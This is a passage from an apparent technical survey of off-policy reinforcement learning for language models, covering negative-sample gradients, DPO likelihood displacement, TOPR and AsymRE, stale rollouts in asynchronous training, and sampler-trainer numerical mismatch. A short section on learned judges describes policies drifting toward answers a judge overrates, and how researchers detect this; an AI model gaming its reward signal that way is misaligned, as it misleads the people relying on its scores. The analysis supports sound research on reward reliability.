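The obvious way to use scored answers is to raise the probability of the good ones and lower that of the bad ones. With rewards of +1 and −1, and no importance ratio, the plain policy gradient (REINFORCE) then maximises

Σ_good μ(y) log π(y) − Σ_bad μ(y) log π(y)

A log-probability cannot exceed zero, so the sum over good answers has a ceiling. It has no lower bound, so the sum over bad answers can grow forever, as Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025) point out in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*. Lowering a bad answer's probability from 1% to 0.01% reduces its log-probability by 4.6 and avoids about one failure in 100 attempts. Lowering it from 0.01% to 0.0001% reduces the log-probability by another 4.6 but avoids only about one failure in 10,000. On-policy training limits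 this problem because the model rarely samples answers that have become very unlikely. With a stored set, the model trains on the same bad answer on every pass, however unlikely it has become.

The push also harms tokens that nobody marked as bad. A language model computes a score, or *logit*, for each possible token and turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. Take three tokens with probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and suppose that the third appeared in a bad answer. The gradient of its log-probability is 1 − 0.01 = 0.99 on its own logit, and minus the token's probability on each of the others. One unit step down therefore changes the logits by +0.90, +0.09 and −0.99:

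| Token | Before | Change in logit | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | +0.90 | 0.956 |
| 2 | 0.09 | +0.09 | 0.043 |
| 3 (punished) | 0.01 | −0.99 | 0.002 |

Token 2 has lost half its share, although no example counted against it. A second step reduces its share to 0.018. Real updates are much smaller, but there are many of them and they push in the same direction.

*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls this the *squeezing effect*. In DPO, it lowers the probability of every response except the one the model is most confident in, according to *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026). Penalizing a likely token instead raises the probability of the alternatives. If the step had gone against token 1, the probabilities would have become 0.88, 0.11 and 0.011. A model's own mistakes consist mostly of tokens it finds likely, but another model's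 mistakes may contain many tokens it would hardly ever write. Training against other models' old failures is therefore more likely to narrow the model's choices than to correct them.

### When the preferred answer loses probability

DPO can reduce its loss while making the preferred answer less likely, as long as the rejected answer's probability falls faster. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this *likelihood displacement*. They reproduced it with a single question and one-token answers. When they trained the small model OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and much of the lost probability went to "Yes".

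The consequences were worse in a more realistic test, which used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to prefer some refusals of unsafe requests over others. The model's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. When both answers in a pair are refusals, lowering the probability of the rejected one can also lower the probability of the preferred one, which makes compliance more likely.

Razin and colleagues trace the effect to pairs whose two answers the network represents similarly. Removing the pairs with the most similar answers prevented the loss of refusals, and worked better than adding a supervised term for the preferred answer. This suggests a particular risk for reasoning data, because a right and a wrong solution to the same problem may share most of their lines. Sampling fresh pairs from the model does not fully solve the problem, since the analysis applies to those pairs too.

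Some developers reduce the mismatch beforehand. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) notes that when the pairs come from another model, a common recommendation is to run supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers first. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) also attributes the problem to the updates on rejected answers, and proposes changing the optimiser to dampen those updates. Dropping rejected answers altogether may go too far, since *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) finds signs that they help DPO generalise better than supervised fine-tuning.

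### Letting go of bad answers

Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE, or TOPR, keeps the bad answers and reduces their weight as the model abandons them. The weights are

good answer: 1
bad answer: the smaller of π(y) ÷ μ(y) and 1

A good answer gets full weight however unlikely the model is to produce it, as in supervised training. A bad answer gets less weight as the model becomes less likely to produce it, so one with a probability of 1% under the behaviour policy and 0.01% under the current model gets a hundredth of full weight. Le Roux and colleagues prove that this weighting gives the objective an upper bound, and that setting any fixed minimum weight for bad answers would remove that bound.

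The TOPR experiments used Llama 3 8B, with 16 stored solutions per GSM8K training question and 32 per MATH question, and no KL penalty. On GSM8K, plain REINFORCE improved at first and then collapsed, until most of its solutions no longer stated an answer in the required form. PPO stalled because its clipping cuts off the gradient once the model being trained differs much from the one that generated the solutions. DPO did better but stayed well below TOPR. On MATH, TOPR almost doubled the model's accuracy. Training on only the good solutions was also stable, but the resulting model was substantially less accurate than with TOPR.

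Accuracy peaked when good answers made up only 10% to 20% of the effective weight. In a set that is half good and half bad, a 10% share means each bad answer counts nine times as much as a good one. Over several rounds of sampling and training on GSM8K, keeping only one good solution per problem and filling the rest of the set with failures gave 79.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for a uniform sample. This worked less well in the early rounds on MATH, where the model had few correct solutions to spare.

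These solutions had at most 512 tokens. If training lowers the probability of an average token in a bad answer by 0.1%, the ratio is about 0.6 for a 512-token answer but about 0.00005 for a 10,000-token answer. On long reasoning, TOPR may stop learning from bad answers almost immediately and become supervised training on the good ones. It is unclear from the experiments whether this happens.

Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, leave out the ratio and lower the baseline instead. Asymmetric REINFORCE, or AsymRE, uses the advantage

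A = reward − (group mean − δ)

with δ slightly above zero. Suppose that four of eight answers are right (+1) and four are wrong (−1). The mean is 0, so the ordinary advantages are +1 and −1. With δ = 0.1 they become +1.1 and −0.9. The extra 0.1 goes to every answer, and even a group of eight failures gets a small push upward. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) accordingly describes AsymRE as ordinary REINFORCE plus some imitation of the older policy.

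Arnal and colleagues prove that, for a model that can set the probability of each answer independently, the result of training changes sharply when the baseline reaches the behaviour policy's average reward. If the baseline is below that average, training converges to a policy that is at least as good on average as the behaviour policy and still gives a range of answers. Otherwise, the policy typically ends up giving a single answer, which need not be the best. In a simulated choice among 100 options, the number of options the trained policy still chose fell to one just as the baseline reached the average.

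Llama 3.1 8B behaved similarly on MATH. The training data came from an older copy of the model, which Arnal and colleagues replaced every 250 updates. All seven runs with the ordinary group mean collapsed, while δ = 0.1 kept training stable. Larger values also kept it stable but slowed learning. Qwen2.5 3B showed the same pattern.

Results were less clear-cut in a later paper, *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026), which compared AsymRE with GRPO on old samples. AsymRE averaged 48.4 across seven mathematics benchmarks, and GRPO averaged 46.4. AsymRE scored higher on four, including MATH-500 by nine points, but lower on the three sets of contest problems (AMC 2023, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025). This may be because imitating the older policy helps less on problems it could seldom solve, though the comparison also used a larger shift (0.5) than Arnal and colleagues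 recommend.

TOPR did best with most of the weight on bad answers, while AsymRE needs to reduce that weight. This is because a bad answer in TOPR loses its effect on training once the model has stopped giving it, whereas in AsymRE the effect continues until the next batch arrives, so the developer has to limit it in advance.

*Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (Cao, Yuan and Xie, 2026) connects the lowered baseline with *pessimism*, the usual remedy in offline reinforcement learning, which assumes the worst about answers that the data barely cover. The paper studies a version of AsymRE with a KL penalty. Without the lowered baseline, its guarantee requires the data to cover every policy that the model could become. With the lowered baseline and enough data, the trained policy does nearly as well as any single policy that the data cover well, so the data still need to cover at least one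 good policy. The KL part of the argument assumes that each token fully determines the next prefix, which holds for plain text but not for an agent whose tools return unpredictable results. OAPL, from *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026), is another method for off-policy data.

### Judges outside their training data

All of this assumes the scores are correct. When a program compares a final answer with a key, the score is as reliable for a new policy's answers as for an old one's. A learned judge has its own coverage problem, because its scores can be unreliable for answers unlike those in its training data. This applies to reward models that score whole answers and to *process reward models*, which grade single steps.

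Suppose that a judge is wrong about every answer in one style and right about all others, and that the behaviour policy uses that style 1% of the time. If the learned policy uses it 40% of the time, C is at least 40 and the judge's error rate rises from 1% to 40%. Reinforcement learning makes such a shift likely if the judge overrates the style, because overrated answers earn high rewards. Fresh rollouts do not help, because the judge was trained on the old data. This problem also affects the comparison between DPO and online reinforcement learning, since Song and colleagues' guarantee for the online method includes the reward model's error multiplied by C.

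*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proves that a reward model fitted to the first policy's answers gives inconsistent estimates for later policies, so more data of the same kind would not remove the error. The proposed remedy is to retrain the reward model every few updates on the same human labels, weighting each answer by its importance ratio. This clearly improved results in summarisation and chat. The method requires the first policy's probabilities for every answer and, like all reweighting, cannot correct for kinds of answer missing from the data.

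A judge can stay reliable as the policy changes. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B against a calibrated judge, one whose stated probability that an answer is right matches how often such answers are right. It then checked all 25,600 samples in each run against an answer key hidden from the judge. Over 100 updates, the judge's average score stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy, so the policy never learned to inflate its average score above its accuracy. The judge's probabilities also tracked the truth about twice as closely as those of an ordinary judge. The test covers a small model and a short run, and a longer run would give the policy more time to find answers that the judge overrates.

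Most tasks that need a learned judge have no answer key for checking the judge's scores. For these tasks, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) recommends watching for changes in the distribution of scores, disagreement among several judges, and answers with unusually high rewards but little independent support. It also advises testing the trained policy with something other than the judge used to train it.

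## Stale samples in asynchronous training

Training data can be out of date even when the model generated it minutes earlier. In *asynchronous* training, some processors generate rollouts while others update the weights, so a rollout often reaches the trainer after newer weights have replaced the ones that produced it. *Staleness* is the number of updates between the weights that produced a rollout and the weights being trained on it.

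### Why sampling and training overlap

A *synchronous* system alternates between generating a batch of rollouts and training on it, so it has to wait for the slowest rollout in each batch. Adding processors does little to speed up a single long rollout. In an example from the slides for *AReaL*, an asynchronous system developed mainly at Tsinghua University and Ant Group, one question takes two hours and the rest of the batch takes ten minutes. A processor with only short rollouts sits idle for 110 of the 120 minutes.

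Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *TAILROLL*, timed requests to a model with 14 billion parameters. The median request took 5 seconds, but 1% took 86 seconds or more. Across all their workloads, the processors used to generate text were idle for 17% to 57% of the generation phase. Better scheduling hardly shortened that phase. A scheduler given the length of every rollout in advance finished within 0.2% of an ordinary scheduler's time, because the longest rollout determined how long the phase took in both cases. *Fast LLM Post-training via Decoupled and Fastest-of-N Speculation* (2025) estimates that about half of all GPU time is lost for a 32-billion-parameter model.

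Asynchronous training frees the trainer from this wait, but the samplers are still idle some of the time. In one workload that Gholipour and colleagues measured, the samplers' idle share rose from 17% to 27% as the permitted staleness increased from zero to two updates, because the additional requests piled up on processors that were already busy.

### One rollout from version 10 to version 18

Suppose that each update produces a new numbered version of the weights, and that a rollout of 12,000 tokens starts under version 10.

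1. The trainer exports version 10, and a sampler converts and loads it. This takes time, so the trainer may already be ahead when generation begins. *Adaptive Scheduling Pipeline for Multi-Instance Asynchronous Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes this delay from the lag that arises when samplers fetch new weights only once every several updates.
2. The sampler writes the rollout. Meanwhile the trainer reaches version 15.
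3. A program scores the rollout, which then waits for the others in its group, since GRPO needs all their rewards to compute an advantage. The finished group joins a pool of data ready for training.
4. The trainer takes the group from the pool. By now it is at version 18.

If the sampler kept version 10 throughout, every token is 8 updates stale. Generation accounts for five of these and waiting for three. Li, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?*, a study from September 2026, write the split as

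mean staleness = mean of (c − v) over all tokens + (j − c)

where v is the version that produced a token, c the trainer's version when the rollout finished, and j its version when it trains on the rollout. The formula also covers samplers that change weights along the way. If the sampler loads a new version every 2,000 tokens, the first 2,000 tokens come from version 10 and the last 2,000 from version 15. The mean staleness falls to 5.5, of which generation contributes 2.5 and waiting still contributes 3.

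How long a rollout waits depends on the size of the pool. If the pool holds four batches and each update uses one, a rollout waits about four updates on average. When samplers produce more than the trainer can use, the pool keeps growing, and adding samplers makes the data staler without making training faster. In Li and colleagues' runs with Qwen3-8B, waiting staleness rose with the backlog while generation staleness stayed fairly stable.

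Agents that use tools make the generation part worse. *MOLT* (2026) describes one agent task ending in seconds while another waits minutes for a tool. Tool calls, file operations and scoring can stretch a task across several updates, as *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026) also points out. The survey *Is Frontier Asynchronous RL Solved?* gives a rough formula for the staleness that builds up if nothing limits it:

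staleness ≈ (time per rollout ÷ time per update) × (sampling processors ÷ training processors)

With equal numbers of processors and two minutes per update, data from ten-minute rollouts is about 5 updates stale, and data from one-hour coding tasks about 30. If the developer sets a lower staleness limit, the trainer will periodically run out of data. Tasks with long rollouts, which gain the most from asynchronous training, therefore also produce the stalest data.

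### Three designs

A synchronous system that makes one update per batch has no staleness. If it makes 32 updates per batch, the last one uses data that is 31 updates old.

Fu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *AReaL*, let sampling and training run independently but limit how far sampling can get ahead. The trainer uses each rollout once, oldest first, in batches of B. Rollout number N should therefore join batch ⌊(N − 1) ÷ B⌋, where the brackets mean rounding down. A sampler may start it only if

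⌊(N − 1) ÷ B⌋ ≤ i + η

where i is the trainer's current version and η the staleness limit. With batches of 512, version 10 and a limit of 4, the system may start 7,680 rollouts in total, enough for batches 0 to 14. Setting η to zero makes the system synchronous. The rule limits the amount of outstanding work, so an unusually slow rollout can still miss its intended batch and exceed the limit.

When new weights arrive, AReaL interrupts all unfinished rollouts, discards their *KV cache*, rebuilds it under the new weights, and continues generating. The KV cache stores intermediate results so that the model doesn't have to reprocess the whole prefix for each token. Without interruptions, samplers would have to finish their longest rollout before loading new weights. Interrupting raised generation speed by 12% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 17% for a 7-billion-parameter model.

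PipelineRL also changes the weights in the middle of a rollout, and relies on doing so after every update to keep the data fresh. The samplers pause briefly, load the new weights and continue with the old cache. Early tokens in a long rollout are then quite stale, while the last ones are nearly fresh. In *PipelineRL*, Piché, Kamalloo and colleagues (2025) tested how much this mixing matters by replaying saved versions of a 7-billion-parameter model, changing the weights up to 32 times in 2,048 tokens. Measured by KL divergence, the mixed rollouts stayed close to what the newest version would have written, and were clearly closer than rollouts written entirely by an old version. Rebuilding the cache made only a slight difference. These results may not hold for current reasoning rollouts, which are often many times longer.

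Published staleness limits differ widely. *Motif 3* (2026) allows one update and *K2-Horizon* (2026) allows five. *RLAX* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues at Apple, 2025) typically has samplers reload at every sixteenth version and accepts rollouts up to 32 versions old. *K2-Horizon* drops a whole rollout if any token is over the limit, which can throw away hours of computation on a long task. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a less wasteful rule, which excludes only the tokens over the limit from the update.

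Staleness limits can also change which questions the model learns from, because long rollouts often come from hard problems. Even with no limit, rollouts from quick tasks reach the trainer first. In *Apriel-Reasoner*, Pardinas, Kamalloo and colleagues (2026) trained one model on five kinds of task. Early in the run, function calling supplied 20.5% of finished rollouts against a target of 10%, and logic puzzles supplied 5.7% against a target of 15%. Drawing more questions from the kinds of task that had fallen behind brought the cumulative shares to within about 0.03 percentage points of their targets on average.

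### AReaL's decoupled objective

PPO and GRPO use the importance ratio r = π ÷ μ both to reweight old data and to limit how far an update moves the policy. For each token they maximise

min(r × A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

where clip replaces a value outside the range with the nearest end of the range. With ε at 0.2, a token with a positive advantage stops contributing to the gradient once r exceeds 1.2.

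On stale data, the clipping range is centered on the old sampler's probabilities when it should be centered on the current model's. Suppose the sampler gave a token 10% probability and later updates have raised it to 20%. The ratio is already 2 before the new update starts. If the token's advantage is positive, clipping blocks any further increase, but if it is negative, the update lowers the probability at double weight. For a token that has fallen from 10% to 5%, the update can raise the probability but not lower it. Once a token's ratio is outside the range, clipping allows only updates that move its probability back toward the old sampler's.

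AReaL's *decoupled objective* splits the ratio in two:

π ÷ μ = (π_prox ÷ μ) × (π ÷ π_prox)

Here π_prox, the *proximal policy*, is a copy of the model from just before the current training step. The trainer divides each batch into several smaller updates, so π moves away from π_prox during the step. The first factor reweights the data and stays fixed during the step, and only the second factor is clipped. In the example, the first factor is 2 and the second starts at 1, so the update can raise the token's probability from 20% to 24% before clipping stops it. Computing the proximal policy's probabilities takes one extra pass over each batch.

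This objective also works for rollouts that mix policy versions. Fu and colleagues prove that such a rollout is equivalent to one from a single behaviour policy that switches weights at the same points. For each token, μ should therefore be the probability under the version that generated it. Like GRPO's ratios, the correction still does not account for how often each policy would have reached the prefix.

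### Speed gained and accuracy lost

Fu and colleagues compared AReaL with a synchronous version of the same system by using both to train models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The staleness limit was 8 for mathematics, scored on AIME 2024, and 4 for programming, scored on LiveCodeBench.

| Model and task | Synchronous, hours | AReaL, hours | Synchronous, score | AReaL, score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, mathematics | 41.0 | 14.8 | 42.0 | 42.2 |
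| 7B, mathematics | 57.7 | 25.4 | 63.0 | 63.1 |
| 14B, programming | 48.8 | 21.9 | 56.7 | 58.1 |
| 32B, programming | 51.1 | 31.1 | 61.2 | 61.0 |

AReaL was 1.6 to 2.8 times faster, with no clear loss of accuracy. The 2.8 figure somewhat overstates its advantage, since verl, a competing synchronous system, needed only 33.6 hours to train the smallest model.

They then varied the staleness limit for the 1.5B model, with and without the decoupled objective:

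| Staleness limit | AIME 2024, ordinary | AIME 2024, decoupled | MATH-500, ordinary | MATH-500, decoupled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (synchronous) | 42.0 | – | 89.2 | – |
| 1 | 41.8 | 42.1 | 89.9 | 89.8 |
| 4 | 23.3 | 42.2 | 66.9 | 89.5 |
| 8 | 35.7 | 41.0 | 87.8 | 89.2 |
| 16 | 35.8 | 38.7 | 87.4 | 89.1 |
| none | 34.0 | 36.9 | 87.1 | 88.1 |

With the decoupled objective, a staleness limit of 8 lowered the AIME score by one point, and having no limit lowered it by five. Scores on MATH-500, which is easier, barely changed. The ordinary objective did much worse on AIME at limits of 4 and above. Its very low scores at 4 are probably due to chance, since each setting was run only once and the scores at 8 and 16 are higher.

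In a test on mathematics with a 7-billion-parameter model and 128 GPUs, PipelineRL reached the same reward about twice as fast as a conventional system making 32 updates per batch, though Piché and colleagues partly estimated the conventional system's speed. The conventional system did not learn stably with 64 updates per batch. PipelineRL learned as much from each rollout as the conventional system did with 8 or 16 updates per batch.

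Plain asynchronous training did worse in the September 2026 study. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with a staleness setting of 8. An update took 26 seconds, compared with 97 for synchronous training, but the best average score on six sets of contest problems fell from 41.1 to 36.3. When the smaller Qwen3-4B solved problems over several turns by running code, the average fell from 45.1 to 29.2. One likely reason for the contrast with AReaL is that these runs clipped around the sampler's recorded probabilities, with no separate proximal policy, but this is only a guess because the models and tasks also differed.

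Li and colleagues recovered the lost performance with PACE, a method that discards some finished rollouts whenever the pool exceeds a target size, starting with those it ranks as stalest. Average scores rose to 41.3 and 47.9, slightly above synchronous training in both settings, and an update in the first setting still took only 28 seconds. On single-turn mathematics, PACE matched synchronous accuracy with 47% less GPU time. Much of the harm therefore seems to have come from rollouts waiting in the pool, and that wait is easier to reduce than the time needed to generate a long rollout.

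### Why the count is a poor measure

A staleness count measures the number of updates, but not their size or whether they moved the weights in the same direction. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, varied both the learning rate, which scales the size of each update, and the number of updates between refreshes of the sampler. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model collapsed after 64 updates with a refresh every 8 updates and a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷. It was still stable after about 1,400 updates with a refresh every 32 updates and a learning rate of 8 × 10⁻⁸. The product of interval and learning rate predicted stability much better than the interval alone. In the main comparison, every run with a product of at most 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ was stable, and every run at 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ or above collapsed.

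Papers also measure staleness in different units. AReaL's limit is in training steps, each of which contains several updates, whereas Piché and colleagues count single updates. A staleness of 8 in AReaL can therefore mean far more than eight changes to the weights.

These differences help explain why reported tolerances for stale data vary so widely. *Is Frontier Asynchronous RL Solved?* found that three common corrections eventually failed at a lag of 12, while *COPC* (2026) reports gains at a lag of 64. In *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, Tian, Xie and Wei (2026) generated rollouts only four times in 4,096 updates, so some data were over 1,000 updates old. With looser clipping and a rule for discarding certain failed rollouts, they matched or beat standard GRPO on four of five models and cut training time by a factor of 1.5 on average.

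Comparing token probabilities measures the change in the policy more directly. One such measure is the *effective sample size*,

(Σ w)² ÷ (N × Σ w²)

where w is a sample's importance ratio and N the number of samples. It equals 1 for fresh data. In the earlier multiplication example, with one ratio of 1.6 and three of 0.8, it is 0.89, so the four old rollouts are worth about 3.6 fresh ones. In PipelineRL, some tokens were more than 50,000 samples old, or about 49 updates, yet the effective sample size was similar to that of a conventional run with 8 updates per batch.

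PACE uses a related measure. After the weights change, it checks how far the probabilities of the tokens already written have moved, and largely disregards generation staleness if they have moved little. Qwen3-8B averaged 41.3 with this measure, against 39.2 when the method ranked rollouts by the plain count. Ranking by the plain count may also discard long solutions to hard problems even though the new model would still be likely to write them.

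Measures of this kind can miss large shifts because they use only text that the old policy produced. Suppose one way of starting a solution has grown from 0.1% of rollouts to 20%, and the others have shrunk in proportion. A batch of 100 old rollouts probably contains no example of that opening, and every rollout in it then has a ratio of about 0.8. Equal ratios give an effective sample size of 1, the same as fresh data. The only sign of the shift is that the average ratio is 0.8 instead of 1.

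The sampler and trainer can assign different probabilities even when staleness is zero. Zhou and colleagues observed probability ratios other than 1 in strictly on-policy training because the two programs added the same numbers in different orders, which changed the rounding.

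## Numerical mismatch between sampling and training software

The sampler and the trainer are usually separate programs, each tuned for its own job. Even with the same weights and prefix, they often assign different probabilities to the next token, a problem known as *training-inference mismatch*. In *Different Parallelism, Same Bits*, Zhu, Xin and colleagues (2026) measured an ordinary run in which the two programs assigned different probabilities to 88.2% of tokens. Most of the differences were tiny, but such differences make even fresh rollouts slightly off-policy.

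### Where the differences come from

Computers round the result of each addition to the nearest number they can store, so the order of addition matters. Marek and Ryabinin give an example in *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026), using a 4-bit format whose positive values are 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6:

(0.5 + 0.5) + 2 = 3
0.5 + (0.5 + 2) = 2

In the second line, 0.5 + 2 should be 2.5, but the format cannot store 2.5 and rounds it to 2. Adding the other 0.5 gives 2 again for the same reason.

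Large models mostly run in BF16, a 16-bit format with eight significant bits. Between 16 and 32, it can store only multiples of 0.125. If rounding raises a token's logit by one step in that range, the token's odds rise by about 13% (a factor of e^0.125). This raises a probability of 50% to 53%, but barely changes one of 99.9%. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* that the typical shift in odds hardly depends on how confident the model is. The importance ratio is therefore furthest from 1 on tokens the model is unsure about.

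A GPU splits each long sum into parts, computes them in parallel and then adds the partial sums, so the order of addition depends on the split. The fastest split depends on how much work the GPU processes at once. A sampler generates one token at a time for each rollout in a changing set, while a trainer processes whole rollouts, so the two split their sums differently. Even within the sampler, the probabilities for one rollout can depend on how many others share its batch.

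Zhu and colleagues changed one setting at a time in a single program, such as the batch size or the number of GPUs sharing a layer. Each change alone produced a difference 95% to 99% as large as the average difference between sampler and trainer. Two runs of the program with identical settings differed by almost as much. In another test, they took a system with no mismatch and changed one input number for one token by the smallest possible amount. The tokens after it differed by 69% to 91% of the usual amount. Removing most of the causes may therefore reduce the mismatch very little.

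Some newer models have another source of mismatch because they replace part of the attention mechanism with a running summary of the text. Training software updates this summary in blocks, while sampling software updates it token by token. The two algorithms are mathematically equivalent but round differently. *IsoExec* (Jiang, 2026) reports differences of up to 0.25 in individual outputs of such a layer.

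Samplers may also use lower precision to save time and memory. According to *Where Rounding Happens Matters* (2026), some store the KV cache in fewer bits or do part of the arithmetic at low precision, which widens the numerical gap between the sampler and a more precise trainer.

Rounding errors can have much larger effects in a *mixture-of-experts* model. Each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a *router* picks a few of them for each token. Suppose the router picks the eight experts with the highest scores. If the eighth and ninth scores are nearly equal, a rounding error can swap those two experts, and the token then passes through different weights. Yu and colleagues compared a mixture-of-experts model with a dense one, in which every token uses all the weights. In the dense model, the differences between the sampler's and trainer's logits were small and bounded,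 as expected from rounding errors. The mixture-of-experts model also had a few very large differences, which became more common when the sampler and trainer chose different experts in more layers.

A different kind of mismatch arises when the sampler removes unlikely tokens before drawing. Top-p sampling with p at 0.95 keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to at least 95%, then rescales those probabilities to sum to 100%. If four tokens have probabilities of 50%, 30%, 15% and 5%, the sampler drops the last and draws the others with probabilities of 52.6%, 31.6% and 15.8%. A trainer that still counts the fourth token computes a ratio of trainer probability to sampler probability of 0.95 for each of the others. Even if truncation removes only 1% of the probability at each token, the ratio for a rollout of 1,000 tokens is 0.99^1000, or about 0.00004.

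The trainer may not detect this. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) had to patch vLLM, a widely used sampler, to get the adjusted probabilities from which it had drawn its tokens, because the version current at the time could not return them directly.

### Evidence that mismatch can ruin training

Yao and colleagues drew attention to the problem in August 2025, with experiments on a dense 32-billion-parameter model. For certain tokens, vLLM gave a probability of 1 and the trainer gave 0, although both had loaded the same weights. Their follow-up paper, *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch in Modern RL Systems*, reports that correcting for the mismatch with truncated importance sampling, which caps the importance ratio, improved training. This suggests that the mismatch was harmful, but a correction can also help for other reasons, such as by making updates smaller.

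A month later, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) described four GRPO runs that had all collapsed. The runs trained Qwen3-14B-Base to solve problems over several turns with tools, using 1,024 rollouts per step and either one or four updates per batch. In every run, reward rose steadily at first, then the gradients suddenly became enormous and the model stopped working. The usual fixes did not help. Because the runs with one update per batch failed too, Liu and colleagues suspected the software rather than the learning algorithm. However, they had no run without mismatch for comparison, and they have since revised the post to limit each claim to the runs that support it.

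*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (May 2026) makes that comparison. It introduces VeXact, a sampler that uses the same model code as the trainer and fixes the order of every addition, so the two produce bit-for-bit identical probabilities. The researchers trained models once with vLLM and once with VeXact, keeping the rest of the recipe the same.

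One example of a mismatch comes from a solution to a contest problem. The sampler generated "The problem states that there exist real numbers". After "states", the trainer's most probable next token was a colon and a line break, with a probability of 56%, so the trainer would probably have generated a different sentence. Such cases are rare. The average difference in a batch was small, but the largest was about 1.0 in log-probability, which means one program gave the token about 2.7 times the probability the other did.

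The cleanest test used plain REINFORCE with one update per batch, so there was no weight lag or clipping. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, the vLLM run improved at first but deteriorated after step 280. Its training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255, and its AIME 2024 score fell from 29.3% to 6.7%. The VeXact run kept improving and reached a reward of 0.753 and an AIME 2024 score of 53.4%. A dense model with 1.7 billion parameters was also less stable with vLLM than with VeXact.

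The authors then trained the small model with GRPO, making four updates per batch. GRPO's ratio uses the old policy's probability for each token, which the trainer can either recompute or take from the sampler's records. When the trainer recomputed it, the reward fell from 0.87 to about 0.40 within 650 steps, partly recovered, and dropped almost to zero after step 1,665. With the sampler's records, the reward fell to about 0.4 and stayed there. With VeXact, also at four updates per batch, it stayed around 0.93, so this much weight lag was harmless on its own. Training with VeXact was also stable with two other random seeds and with a Llama model.

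According to the VeXact paper, recomputing fails because it compares the trainer with itself and leaves out the program that drew the token. Using the probabilities the sampler recorded fixes this, but the update still improves the policy as the trainer computes it, and the improvement may not carry over to the sampler. In the first ten steps of a run on GSM8K, 17.3% of token probabilities moved in the wrong direction given their advantage, compared with none when using VeXact.

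These failures can be hard to see in advance. In the run with recomputed probabilities, the usual estimates of KL divergence stayed close to those of the healthy run for the first 700 steps, even though the reward was already falling. The estimates compared two versions of the trainer's policy, so they did not measure the gap between the trainer and the sampler.

Zhu and colleagues found a similar result with a different exact system, UNIMATCH, using the same mixture-of-experts model and a recipe based on VeXact's. Their run with ordinary software peaked near step 220, then fell from 34.3% to 2.2% on AIME 2024 by step 300. Truncated importance sampling delayed the collapse by only 20 steps. The UNIMATCH run reached 36.7% and was still improving. They ran each setting only once, but two groups have seen training collapse with ordinary software and not when the sampling and training software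 agreed exactly.

They also compared the mismatch with the change caused by one update. Among tokens about which the model was equally uncertain, the median mismatch was 65% to 96% as large as that change. So the importance ratio, which is meant to measure how far the policy has moved, reflects rounding almost as much as learning. The errors don't fully average out, because the sampler draws a token more often when it gives that token a higher probability than the trainer does. The resulting one-sided error was only 7% to 10% of the average mismatch during normal training, but had reached 51% when the collapse began.

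### Reducing the mismatch

The simplest remedy is a more precise number format. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi and colleagues, 2025) attributes the mismatch to rounding in BF16 and recommends FP16, which also uses 16 bits but has 11 bits of precision instead of eight. Between 16 and 32, adjacent FP16 values are 1/64 apart, compared with 1/8 in BF16, so moving a logit by one step changes the odds by 1.6% instead of 13%. However, FP16 has a much smaller range. It cannot store numbers above 65,504, and very small gradients become zero unless the trainer scales them up first. Marek and Ryabinin agree that FP16 greatly reduces the mismatch, but note that some remains.

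Raising precision in only one program is not enough. In *Defeating the Trainer-Generator Precision Mismatch in TRL*, Dirhoussi, Gallouédec and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model on a task that rewards shorter answers, so the best policy is to stop immediately. The model failed to learn even this with TRL's default 32-bit setting. They attribute the failure to the trainer and sampler using different precision.

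Developers can also use higher precision only where errors matter most. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a run in which both the sampling and training software computed the final logits and the routers' choices in 32 bits. The two programs also shared one set of weights, which avoided a separate low-precision copy, although rollouts could still come from an earlier version of the weights.

*Batch-invariant kernels* address differences in the order of addition. A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation on a GPU. A batch-invariant kernel splits its sums the same way however many rollouts share the batch, so it cannot always use the fastest split. Other causes of mismatch remain. When Zhu and colleagues used these kernels but reduced the number of GPUs sharing each layer from four to two, 98.3% of the usual mismatch returned. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes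 That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* addresses that cause by adding partial sums in a fixed tree, which gives the same bits whatever the number of GPUs.

For truncated sampling, the sampler can record which tokens it kept, and the trainer can apply the same mask before computing probabilities. In the example above, both programs would then give the first token a probability of 52.6%, and its ratio would return to 1. This requires storing and transferring a list of permitted tokens for every position. vLLM's documentation, which *Sampler Replay* (2026) cites, now has a page on a sampling mask for training.

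### Routing replay and router drift

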